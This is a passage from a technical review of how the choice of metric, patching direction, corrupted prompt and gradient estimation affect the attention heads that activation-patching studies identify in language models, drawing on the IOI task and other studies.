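The metric is $S$ for the right answer to the original prompt minus $S$ for the right answer to the altered prompt, which generalises logit difference to longer answers. For "New York" and "New Jersey", the terms for "New" cancel, leaving the logit difference between "York" and "Jersey" after "New". The researcher therefore doesn't have to specify where the answers diverge. But a patch that stops the model from writing "New" would leave the difference unchanged, so the two totals are worth reporting as well.

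The chart study patched image tokens, layers and prompt positions, not heads. No head-patching study seems to use this score yet, although the formula allows it. A researcher would have to decide whether to patch the head only while the model reads the prompt or also at each answer token. Patching at each answer token requires the clean and corrupted runs to process the same answer tokens, so that each stored output has a matching position.

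A sum of log-probabilities tends to be lower for longer answers. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) corrects for this by dividing by the number of tokens:

$$\bar{S}(a) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid \text{prompt},\, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

The study measures a model's confidence in its answers by the average log-probability per token, and its patches replace the residual stream, not the outputs of individual heads. Averaging is less helpful for scoring patches. If both answers have the same number of tokens, the length cancels from the normalised effect. If the lengths differ, averaging can distort the result. Suppose the right answer has one token and the wrong answer has four, and a patch raises the log-probability of the right answer by 1 and lowers that of the wrong answer's first token by 1, leaving its other tokens unchanged. The model's preference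 has shifted by 2, but the difference between the averages shifts by only 1.25. The plain sum of log-probabilities is therefore better for comparing two fixed answers, because the difference between the sums is the log of the ratio of the answers' probabilities.

### Freely generated text

A metric that scores one fixed answer doesn't work when many different responses would be acceptable. *Weight Patching* studied instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas. Its main example, English Capital, requires the response to be in capital letters. The study let the models write freely and measured how often their responses followed the instruction.

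The paper first ranked heads by patching activations from an instruction-tuned Llama model into its base model. Disabling a few of the top heads in the tuned model sharply reduced its accuracy, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. The paper concludes that these heads pass on a signal that other components create. But accuracy on generated text can't show how close the base model came to succeeding with these heads restored, because a response with one lower-case word and a response with no words in capitals both count as failures.

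Generated text is also a noisy measure. A patch that changes one early token can change everything after it, so a small shift in logits may change the response completely or not at all. Generating the text also takes a lot of compute. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, so generating one 7,000-token response for each would take about 8 million tokens per problem.

In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the model on the first 2,048 tokens of existing responses while they patched its heads, and measured the effect on its internal state. Because the text was fixed, the model didn't have to generate a new response for each of these interventions. They used free generation for far fewer interventions.

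### Internal readouts

The attention that a name mover pays to each name, which Heimersheim and Nanda suggest as a metric, is the simplest internal readout in the IOI task. For head 9.9 at the last token $T$, a researcher could measure

$$m = A_{T,\text{Mary}} - A_{T,\text{John}}$$

and patch the S-inhibition heads one at a time. This isolates the step in which those heads redirect the name mover, before later heads can compensate. The readout does saturate, because attention weights come from a softmax and add up to 1. The difference between the two attention scores before the softmax avoids this, just as logit difference does at the output.

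Attention also doesn't show what a head writes. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with a question whose answer, "Yuki", the model must infer from a mention of the Eiffel Tower. One hypothetical head gives "Eiffel Tower" 30% of its attention but writes nothing that supports "Yuki". Another gives it only 8% but strongly raises the logit of "Yuki". A readout based on attention would wrongly rank the first head higher.

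A direction in the residual stream can capture a broader state. Zhu and colleagues studied Qwen3 models, which can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. They trained the models by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems in the direct mode, and the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 17% to 43%. To test whether training had partly reactivated the reasoning mode, they had the original model read the same text in both modes and took the difference between its average internal states, $v$. If $\delta$ is the change in the average state caused by training or by a patch, its size along that direction is

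$$\alpha = \frac{\delta \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means that the state has moved as far along $v$ as it would if the model switched modes.

For each head, Zhu and colleagues replaced the original model's output with the trained model's output on the same tokens. They then divided the resulting $\alpha$ by that of the fully trained model. A single head produced 44% of the shift in the 8-billion-parameter model, 37% in the 4-billion one and 54% in the 1.7-billion one. The figures were almost the same on responses they hadn't used to rank the heads. A head can't affect a state that the model has already computed, so the choice of layer determines which heads can be measured. They measured $\alpha$ three quarters of the way through the network, which leaves out the heads in the last quarter.

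When Zhu and colleagues restored the original model's values along the single direction $v$ while the trained model wrote its answers, only 22% of the accuracy gain disappeared. Restoring eight directions that separate the two modes removed 75%. Much of what improved the answers therefore lay outside the direction that the head scores measured, so the 44% figure for one head should not be read as its share of the accuracy gain.

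Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues allows a comparison between $\alpha$ and KL divergence, although it blocked attention instead of patching heads. The prompt for the direct mode contains an empty reasoning section, and they prevented selected heads from attending to it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, blocking the 5% of heads that attended to this section most gave an $\alpha$ of 0.78 and reduced the KL divergence from the reasoning mode by 72%. In the smallest model, blocking the top 1% gave an $\alpha$ of only 0.11 but reduced the divergence by 25%.

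*Weight Patching* compared an internal readout with KL divergence more directly. Its readout was the similarity between the patched model's state and a vector representing the instruction. This vector was the average difference between the tuned model's states with and without the instruction. Besides the matching heatmaps for Llama-3.1-8B, the paper reports a very high overlap between the two metrics' top 20 heads on the capital-letters task.

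This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from a favourable case. Adding the instruction vector to the base model had already made it follow the instruction much more often. The study analysed only six types of instruction, because the vectors for the others were too weak. There is less reason to expect the readout to select the same heads as an output metric when nobody has shown that the vector controls the behaviour.

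A head can also represent a task clearly without contributing much to the answer. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* ranked heads in 17 models in three ways, using a task of completing patterns such as AAABAAA with B. The first ranking was based on patching effects on the probability of the right answer, estimated from gradients in most of the models. The second was based on how consistently a head's output represented the same pattern across languages and formats, and the third on how closely its output resembled recordings of human brain activity.

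The study then set the heads' outputs to zero in the order of each ranking and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random heads:

| Ranking | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching effect | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Representation of the pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to brain activity | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

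The heads selected by each of the three rankings mattered more than random ones, but the patching effect was by far the best way to identify which heads the model's answers depended on. Similarity to brain activity was almost unrelated to the patching effect, with an average correlation of 0.017 across the models.

### When a new definition changes the heads

Choosing a metric for a broad ability can amount to choosing which ability to study. For example, researchers use "in-context learning" to mean either learning a task from examples in the prompt, which they measure by accuracy, or predicting later parts of a text better than earlier ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) used the second meaning and identified induction heads as the main mechanism. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

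Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified induction heads by their attention on repeated sequences of random tokens, without any patching. For function-vector heads, they did use patching. They shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced a head's output with its average output on intact examples of the task, and measured the rise in the probability of the right answer $y$:

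$$S_{\text{FV}} = p_{\text{patch}}(y) - p_{\text{corr}}(y)$$

In their main comparison, Yin and Steinhardt ablated the selected heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured the effect in two ways. Few-shot accuracy was the share of correct answers after ten examples, over 19 tasks. Token-loss difference was the model's loss (the negative log-probability of the actual token) on the 50th token of a text minus its loss on the 500th, averaged over 10,000 texts. Many function-vector heads also behave somewhat like induction heads, so when Yin and Steinhardt ablated one type, they left the top 2% of the other intact.

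| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | Falls substantially, especially in larger models | Changes less than when induction heads are removed |
| Induction heads | Falls about as much as for random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Changes more, in models above 345 million parameters |

Which type of head mattered more therefore depended on the metric. The gap between the two types in token-loss difference narrowed as models grew, and in the smallest models neither type affected that metric much more than random heads did.

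The accuracy comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on answers in few-shot prompts but selected induction heads only by attention. They reduced this advantage by selecting the heads on some tasks and testing them on others. The advantage also can't explain why induction heads mattered more for token-loss difference.

Token-loss difference subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another, so it misses damage that affects both equally. If removing a head raises the loss on the 50th and 500th tokens by 0.3 each, the score doesn't change, although the model has become worse at predicting both. The score can even improve if the loss rises more on the 50th token. This may be why *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* found that removing most other heads appeared to increase in-context learning.

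A head's score also depends on how retrieval is defined. Earlier studies identified "retrieval heads" by asking models to find a sentence in a long text and repeat part of it. A head scored highly if the token it attended to most was in that sentence and matched the token the model wrote. Gema and colleagues used questions that require an inference from the sentence, so the answer may not share any words with it. The head with the highest score for literal copying, 0.97, scored 0.03 on these questions.

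Their own method involves no patching and scores a head by how much it contributes to the answer's logit from the relevant sentence, compared with the rest of the text. To test the selected heads, they replaced each head's query, the vector that determines where it attends, with an average. They then measured the overlap between the generated and correct answers with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share.

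In Qwen3-8B, the ROUGE-L score was 0.401 before any ablation. Disabling the 50 heads that Gema and colleagues' method ranked highest reduced it to 0.000, while disabling the top 50 literal-copying heads reduced it only to 0.292. On a benchmark that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, however, disabling the literal-copying heads hurt performance more in the Gemma and OLMo models.

Gema and colleagues also compared their scores with real activation patching in two models. They removed or scrambled the relevant sentence to create the corrupted prompt, restored one head at a time and measured the effect with the first-token logit difference described above. Of the ten heads with the largest patching effects, only two in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also in the top ten by their own scores.

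Several differences could explain the small overlap. The writing score counts only a head's direct contribution, but it covers every token of the answer. Patching also includes the head's influence through later layers, but its metric covers only the first token. Patching one head can also understate its role if other heads provide the same information. Gema and colleagues therefore treat their top heads as important collectively rather than individually.

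## How does the rest of the experiment change what a metric reports?

A head's score also depends on the direction of the patch, the corrupted prompt, the other heads that respond to the patch, and whether the score comes from a real patch or an estimate. Choosing another metric can remove the differences in score that come from the metric's shape, but no output metric can remove those already present in the model's logits.

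### Denoising and noising start from opposite ends

Denoising starts from the corrupted run, where the right answer is unlikely, and noising starts from the clean run, where it is likely. Suppose there are two possible answers, with a logit difference of 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run. Patching a certain head shifts the difference by 1.4 in either direction. As a share of the gap between the two runs, its effect is:

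| Metric | Denoising (−3.5 to −2.1) | Noising (3.5 to 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 20% | 20% |
| Probability | 8% | 8% |
| Log-probability | 38% | 2.5% |
| KL divergence | 39% | 1.4% |

The head's score is about 15 times as high in denoising as in noising when measured by log-probability, and about 28 times as high when measured by KL divergence. A researcher who switched from denoising to noising and kept the same cut-off could easily miss the head.

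Probability gives equal scores here only because the example is symmetric. On the IOI task, GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 48% in the clean run and 3% in the corrupted run. If every prompt had these averages, raising the logit of "Mary" by 1 relative to all other tokens in denoising would add about 5 percentage points, while lowering it by 1 in noising would remove about 23 points. On an easier task with a clean probability of 99%, the same change in noising would remove less than 2 points. A head can therefore look weak because the probability starts near 0 in denoising or near 1 in noising.

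### Differences that no output metric removes

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a difference between the two directions that does not depend on the metric. Suppose components A and B both feed into component C, and only C affects the output directly. C may need both inputs to be clean (an AND gate) or just one of them (an OR gate).

| | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Breaks the behaviour |
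| C needs either A or B | Restores the behaviour | No effect, because B is still clean |

Noising finds all three components of the AND gate, while denoising finds only C. For the OR gate, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C. When a patch has no effect in this table, it leaves the logits unchanged. Every output metric is a function of the logits, so they all give the head a score of zero. If the logits changed but the score barely did, a different metric may help. If the logits didn't change, the researcher needs to patch in the other direction or patch several components together.

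Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt is random words. Noising shows that the model needs the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves "Peace" missing. Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean value already reflects everything before it.

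If the researcher corrupts only "Nobel", however, "Peace" is already in place, and restoring the head should bring back "Prize". The same head then goes from having no effect to fully restoring the answer, even though the metric and direction are the same.

The IOI circuit has a similar structure. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the name movers' attention as an example of an AND, because it depends on both which names the sentence contains and which name is repeated. Restoring the signal about the repeat works when the corrupted prompt has the same names in the same places, but if the names are different, that signal alone can't produce "Mary".

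### What the corrupted prompt changes

Small changes to the prompt can isolate different kinds of information. The first four corrupted prompts below follow Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, and the last follows a suggestion by Nanda. The clean prompt is "John and Mary went to the office. John gave a book to".

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The recipient's name and its position |
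| Mary and John … Mary | The recipient's name, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether any name is a repeat |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and whether any name is a repeat |
| Mary and John … John | The recipient's position, but not the name |

Each prompt also gives the metric a different baseline. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) used the third kind of corruption, replacing the second "John" with a new name. This left the two original names about equally likely, so the logit difference fell from 3.80 on clean prompts to 0.03 on corrupted ones. Replacing the second "John" with the other original name would have made it strongly negative.

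With a baseline near zero, the gap is about half as large, so a head that adds one logit has about twice the normalised effect. Shrinking all the logits no longer looks like recovery, but because the corrupted prompt no longer contains a repeated name, the sweep also picks up heads that respond to repetition in general.

The last prompt in the table causes a different problem because "Mary" is the right answer to both prompts. The gap in logit difference should therefore be close to zero, which makes normalised effects meaningless. Individual patches could still have large effects. For example, patching a head that passes on only the position of the repeated name would make the name movers avoid the wrong position, and the patched run could favour "John" even though neither original run did. For a pair like this, the researcher should report the change in logits without normalising it.

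A bias toward one name can shift the baseline too. Nanda found that a constant term in GPT-2 small raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", roughly a third of the logit difference in that example. The constant cancels when a researcher subtracts one run's logit difference from another's. It doesn't cancel for probability, because it changes where each patch starts on the curve that converts logits to probabilities. Using each pair of names in both roles balances the bias across the prompts, but the curve still affects the result for each prompt.

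Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt when looking for heads. Denoising tends to find too little and noising too much, and a narrow set of prompts reduces both problems. To confirm a circuit, they recommend a wider set of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

### Why noise and token replacement disagree

In Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments, the original answer kept an average probability of 0.03 after token replacement and 0.13 under Gaussian noise. Replacement gives the model clear evidence for "John", whereas noise removes the evidence for "Mary" without supplying a new answer.

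That alone doesn't explain why the probability of "Mary" is 13%. If the model just couldn't choose between the names, "Mary" should keep about 25%, half of the roughly 50% that the two names share in the clean run. The lower value means that noise also moved probability to other tokens, left "John" ahead on many prompts, or both.

The name movers' attention is more evidence that noise disrupts the model. Under noise, the share of their attention going to "Mary" fell from 0.58 to 0.26, whereas token replacement only swapped the names' roles. When Zhang and Nanda restored the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, the logit difference recovered fully after token replacement, but under noise the normalised effect was only 0.49 and the name movers' attention didn't return to its usual pattern.

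A researcher who used noise could conclude that the S-inhibition heads carry half of the relevant information. The comparison suggests instead that noise damaged something else that the name movers rely on. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence for this tentative, but they recommend token replacement whenever a suitable replacement exists.

Noise doesn't always distort results in the same direction:

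- For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of patching MLP layers was two to five times as high under noise as under token replacement. The peak was weaker under replacement by both logit difference and probability.
- For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peaks, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed.
- For the later-years task in GPT-2 small, probability selected three positive heads with token replacement and seven under noise. Only 7.10 and 9.1 were on both lists.

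The amount of noise also matters. Zhang and Nanda followed earlier work and used noise with a standard deviation three times that of the token vectors. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise, the model can sometimes still give the right answer. In those cases, any patch would have little left to restore.

### Why some corruptions hide the name movers

Which token the researcher corrupts can matter more than how they corrupt it. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, while corrupting the other two names revealed all three when the metric was logit difference.

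This is probably because "Mary" is still in the prompt for the name movers to copy when only the second "John" changes. Restoring one S-inhibition head can then redirect several name movers at once, whereas restoring one name mover changes only that head's contribution. The S-inhibition heads therefore have large effects, which also raise the cut-off that the name movers have to pass.

When random names replace "Mary" and the first "John", redirecting attention can't bring "Mary" back, because the word isn't in the prompt. The name movers' stored outputs still contain "Mary", so restoring them raises its logit directly. Zhang and Nanda likewise say the results differ because each corruption traces different information, and they suggest trying several tokens where the task allows it. If a corruption barely tests the name movers' role, no metric can recover that role in full.

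### How backup heads hide a contribution

When backup heads compensate for a patched head, the patched run's logits include that compensation, so the patched head's measured effect is smaller under every output metric.

A head's total effect $T$ is the sum of its direct effect $D$, which is what it writes to the output itself, and its indirect effect $I$, which passes through later components. If later components make up for a share $c$ of the direct effect, and there are no other indirect effects, then

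$$T = D + I = D - cD = (1-c)\,D$$

Suppose head X adds 1.0 to the logit difference in favour of "Mary", and backup heads replace 70% of that when X is removed. Head Y adds 0.5 and has no backup. In noising, removing X lowers the logit difference by 0.3 and removing Y lowers it by 0.5, so Y ranks first even though X normally contributes twice as much. Dividing both effects by the same gap doesn't change the ranking.

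McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts about facts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways:

1. **Direct effect.** They multiplied the layer's output by the unembedding, with the normalisation scale fixed, and recorded its contribution to the centred logit of the model's top answer.
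2. **Total effect.** They replaced the layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts, one at a time, and recorded how much the same logit changed.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of replacing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. It was expected to be at least as large, because replacing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. The two measures also had a low correlation, except in the late layers.

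In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. The contributions of most other attention layers barely changed. Many later MLPs normally lower the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the replacement, which also limited the drop in that logit.

This study is the source of the 70% compensation figure that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. It replaced whole attention layers, so the figure may not hold for single heads. McGrath and colleagues also found backup behaviour in a model trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. This rules out Nanda's suggestion that GPT-2 small learned the behaviour from dropout.

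The later estimates by Rushing and Nanda (30%, from layer normalisation) and by McDougall and colleagues (39%, from weaker suppression by the negative heads) can't be added together. The first is a share of a head's direct contribution, and the second of the compensation for the missing name movers.

Nanda distinguishes this behaviour, which he calls serial redundancy, from parallel redundancy, where several heads do the same job all the time. The choice of metric matters much more for parallel redundancy. Suppose there are two possible answers, and two heads each add 3 to the logit difference, for a total of 6. Removing one head lowers the logit difference to 3, which shows the head's full contribution. The probability of the correct answer only falls from 99.8% to 95.3%, and accuracy doesn't change. If a backup head instead restores the missing 3 logits, none of the three metrics changes.

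The kind of patch can determine whether later heads compensate. Setting head 9.9's output to zero changes the contributions of a backup name mover and a negative name mover in later layers. Nanda suggests that replacing the output with one from another prompt might preserve whatever signal indicates to later heads that 9.9 is working. Denoising may also trigger less compensation, because the name movers are already active in the corrupted run, although they copy the wrong name.

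### Direct effects find different heads

Measuring the direct effect avoids most of this compensation, but it can't replace patching. AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum et al., 2024) points out that it misses components that influence the answer only through others. A head can directly affect the next word only from the last position, so the duplicate-token heads, which act at the second "John", would score zero. The S-inhibition heads do act at the last position, but they work mainly by redirecting the name movers, so measuring their direct effect would miss most of their influence.

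Comparing a head's direct and total effects is more informative than choosing one. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests that later components compensate, while the reverse suggests that the head works through later components. Both effects should be measured in logit difference, because the direct effect is a contribution to the logits. If only the total effect were converted to probability, the difference between the two would also reflect saturation.

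Kramár and colleagues calculated the ratio of direct to total effect for neurons in Pythia-12B. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons that had a direct effect. Two neurons that a fast estimate had missed had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, because indirect effects cancelled most of their direct effects.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Patching every head separately is slow in large models. For a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, patching each head at each position would take 120,000 runs. Nanda's attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch from one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass. He estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster.

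The method assumes that the metric changes in a straight line as the head's output moves from one value to the other. For denoising, the estimate is

$$E \approx (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\right|_{\text{corrupted run}}$$

where $h$ is the head's output. For noising, the two outputs swap places and the gradient comes from the clean run. Because an output metric depends on the head only through the logits, the gradient splits into two factors:

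$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial h} = \sum_t \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_t}\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial h}$$

The second factor describes how the head affects each logit and is the same for every metric. The first depends only on the metric:

| Metric | Gradient with respect to the logit of token $t$ | Where it vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 for "Mary", −1 for "John", 0 for the rest | Nowhere |
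| Log-probability | $1 - p_t$ for "Mary", $-p_t$ for the rest | When "Mary" is nearly certain |
| Probability | $p_{\text{Mary}}$ times the gradient of log-probability | When "Mary" is nearly certain or nearly impossible |
| KL divergence from the clean run | $p_t - p^{\text{clean}}_t$ | At the clean run |
| Accuracy | 0 | Everywhere except at ties, where it is undefined |

The KL result follows from the definition of $D$. Only the term $-\sum_t p^{\text{clean}}_t \log p_t$ depends on the patched run, and its derivative with respect to $z_t$ is $p_t - p^{\text{clean}}_t$. A noising estimate takes its gradient from the clean run, where the two probabilities are equal, so it gives every head a score of zero. A denoising estimate still works because its gradient comes from the corrupted run.

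Accuracy is worse because its gradient provides no information in either direction. Even if a head changes the answer on half the prompts, a tiny change to its output normally changes no answers.

A numerical example shows how far the estimates can be off. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a patch shifts the logit difference by exactly 4:

| Metric | Denoising from −3.5: actual | Denoising: estimate | Noising from 3.5: actual | Noising: estimate |
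|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Probability | 59 points | 11 points | −59 points | −11 points |
| Log-probability | 3.06 | 3.88 | −0.94 | −0.12 |
| KL divergence | −2.94 | −3.77 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Accuracy | Wrong to right | No change | Right to wrong | No change |

On a single prompt, estimates based on probability and log-probability rank the heads identically, even when the probability gradient is small, because each head's probability estimate is its log-probability estimate multiplied by the same number, $p_{\text{Mary}}$. As with exact effects, averaging over prompts can change the order. A prompt on which "Mary" starts at 0.1% contributes very little to the average probability estimate, so a head that would produce the right answer there could go unnoticed.

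### Errors that start inside the model

Logit difference removes the final softmax from the calculation, but the rest of the model is still nonlinear. In Nanda's tests on the IOI task, the gradient-based estimates were good for head outputs but poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer. A head's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, so replacing it tends to keep the model closer to the point where the gradient was accurate.

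Kramár and colleagues identified two ways the estimate can miss an important component, the first of which is saturated attention. If a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change in its query has almost no effect, although a full patch might redirect its attention completely. They address this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the steps that follow.

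The second is cancellation. If a component's direct effect is 5 and its indirect effect is −4, the total is 1. A 25% error in estimating the indirect effect can bring the estimated total to zero. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the estimates, since blocking the right layer breaks the cancellation.

Their main metric was the negative log-probability of the right answer. When they tried three metrics on the IOI task in Pythia-12B, the quality of the rankings changed little. The direction of patching mattered more, as their improved method performed notably worse for denoising than for noising. They had no satisfactory explanation for this, but the denoising tests included logit difference, so a saturated output metric is unlikely to be the whole reason.

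Nanda found that the gradient can be large for a backup head even when fully patching that head has almost no effect. The head's response may rise and then fall as the patch moves from one value to the other, so the slope can be steep at the start even though the net change is small. The estimate is wrong, but it can help a researcher find a head that patching alone would miss.

### Averaging gradients along the way

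Integrated gradients reduce the problem of flat starting points by measuring the slope at several points between the two runs. If a researcher moves one head's output gradually from $h$ to $h'$ and keeps its inputs fixed, the average slope gives the exact effect:

$$m(h') - m(h) = (h' - h) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla m\big(h + \alpha(h' - h)\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the noising example, the actual KL divergence was 0.83 and the ordinary estimate was 0. Averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points, ending at the clean run, gives 0.60. More points would bring the estimate closer to 0.83.

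Calculating this path separately for components in every layer is slow. Hanna and colleagues instead blend the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts and run the model on each blend. Five blends are enough to get gradients for every connection in the model. The result is no longer guaranteed to be exact, because everything in the model changes along the path, not just one component.

They compared this method with ordinary attribution patching and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small, scoring connections between components rather than whole heads. The task metric was logit difference for IOI, gender bias and capital cities, and probability difference for later years, subject–verb agreement and word categories. They also used KL divergence with exact patching and integrated gradients, but not with ordinary attribution patching, where it would have been useless.

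They then built circuits from the highest-scoring connections and measured how much of the full model's performance each circuit recovered:

- **Indirect objects.** With logit difference, circuits based on exact patching soon recovered more than 80%, while those based on either gradient method levelled off at about 60%. Exact patching lost this advantage when it used KL divergence.
- **Subject–verb agreement.** Ordinary estimates produced circuits that failed completely until they had 1,000 connections. They had missed an essential connection from the input to the first MLP layer, which all the other methods found.
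- **Word categories.** With 2,000 connections, the circuit from integrated gradients and KL divergence matched the full model's performance. The ordinary estimate's circuit got only halfway, and neither exact-patching circuit did as well as the KL one.

No single metric was best. KL divergence worked well once integrated gradients gave it a usable slope, and the smallest circuits that recovered at least 85% came from either KL with integrated gradients or exact patching. But Hanna and colleagues caution that the KL circuit for word categories may have done so well partly because it left out components that work against the right answer. They also measured performance with the task metrics, so a high score doesn't show that a circuit matches the full output distribution.

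Scores from integrated gradients had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching on each task, always higher than for ordinary estimates. The ordinary estimates matched the exact ranking better over all connections, but integrated gradients matched it better among roughly the top 50, which probably mattered more for the circuits.

Three blends were enough for good results on the three tasks where the researchers varied the number of blends. Averaging the gradients from just the clean and corrupted prompts worked about as well on every task except subject–verb agreement. For KL divergence, this average is half the corrupted prompt's gradient, because the clean prompt's gradient is zero.

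### How well do the estimates work in a large model?

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (September 2026) compared gradient estimates with exact patching for all 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B. The metric was the probability of the right answer on a pattern-completion task. Exact patching replaced each head's output on corrupted prompts with its average output on clean ones.

| Comparison | Agreement |
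|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of the effects | 0.983 |
| Spearman correlation of the ranks | 0.60 |
| Overlap of the top 20 heads | 95% |
| Overlap of the top 50 heads | 90% |
| Overlap of the top 150 heads | 91% |

The two correlations differ because a few heads with large effects can dominate the Pearson correlation, while the Spearman correlation weights all ranks equally. The estimate was therefore reliable for finding the strongest heads but not for ordering the thousands of others.

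This result is better than the problems with saturated probabilities might suggest. Patching one head out of 5,120 usually changes the output only slightly, so the slope may stay nearly constant during the patch. The Pearson correlation also isn't affected by any scale factor that all the heads share. If every estimate were a fifth of the true effect, the correlation would still be 1, so a value of 0.983 doesn't show that the estimates are the right size.

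The check covers only denoising, on one model and one task, with one metric. If it were repeated with KL divergence in the noising direction, every estimate would be zero.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to choose candidates and then patching those exactly. This removes false positives, but it can't recover a head that the estimates left out. To look for missed heads, they patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to calculate an upper limit on the effect that the estimates could have missed. Logit difference is a good metric for choosing candidates because its gradient doesn't vanish at the output.

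## How can a researcher test the heads that a metric selects?

Ranking the heads in a sweep always produces a top ten, even if no head contributes to the behaviour. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affects the logit difference, but each head's measured average effect has a standard error of 0.1 logits. The highest of the 144 averages will then be around 0.26, and a researcher can't tell from the ranking that it is noise. On new prompts, the same head would average about zero.

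A stable ranking can mislead too. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) searched Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, for heads that look at the part of an image a question refers to. They ranked the heads by attention, not by patching. Two random halves of the same data gave top-100 lists that shared at least 96 heads. But a median of only 49 heads stayed on the list when they measured attention from different tokens, such as the question's words instead of the prompt's last token. The heads chosen from the last token's attention also failed a causal test. Blocking their attention to the image did no more harm than doing the same to random heads.

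A programming error can also produce a ranking that looks normal. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads end to end and multiplies the result by one matrix, which mixes them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that was meant to remove one head but zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, so it removed a little of every head's output. On a copying task, the faulty scores had a correlation of 0.06 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. The error would have affected every metric calculated from those runs. Huang's corrected code starts with automatic checks that the intervention changes only the chosen head's slice and that removing the intervention restores the original output.

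### Comparing metrics on the same runs

A researcher who has saved the logits can calculate several metrics from the same patched runs. The heads on which they disagree deserve a closer look:

| Pattern | Possible explanation | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect on logit difference, little on probability | Saturation, or suppression of the wrong answer | Each answer's log-probability |
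| Large effect on probability, none on logit difference | The head raises both answers | The combined probability of the two answers |
| Large effect on KL divergence, none on logit difference | The head changes other tokens | The tokens whose probabilities changed most |
| Positive by logit difference, negative by log-probability | The patch damages the output | Each answer's centred logit |

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, show how much such a check can change. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They patched heads between runs that differed in the requested shape and in the order of the shapes. They chose the letters so that one answer would mean the patch had carried the requested shape, and another would mean it had carried the location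 of the answer.

To find the heads that carry the request, they patched each head's query, the vector that determines what the head attends to. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the logit of the "request" letter relative to that of the model's original answer. Patching the top eight heads together produced the request letter in 81.0% of cases and the location letter in 8.1%. They then ranked the heads again, this time subtracting the effect on the location letter. It took 128 heads from the new ranking to pass the same threshold, but patching them produced the request letter in 94.5% of cases and never produced the location letter. The eight heads from the first ranking therefore carry some other information along with the request, while the 128 from the second isolate the request.

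Heimersheim and Nanda write that agreement between all the metrics is stronger evidence than any one metric. Agreement makes errors caused by the shape of a single metric less likely. But output metrics all use the same logits, so they share any problem with the prompts or the patch. This is probably why head 0.10 had a negative effect on all three metrics in Zhang and Nanda's experiments with Gaussian noise.

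Two measures can also agree because they have a common cause. *Representations in Motion* (2026) patched up to 30 top-ranked heads together and measured both the model's answers and the rotation of its internal states. The two effects rose together, while patching random heads had almost no effect on either. The paper concludes that something probably causes both, not that the rotation changes the answers.

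### Patching the heads together

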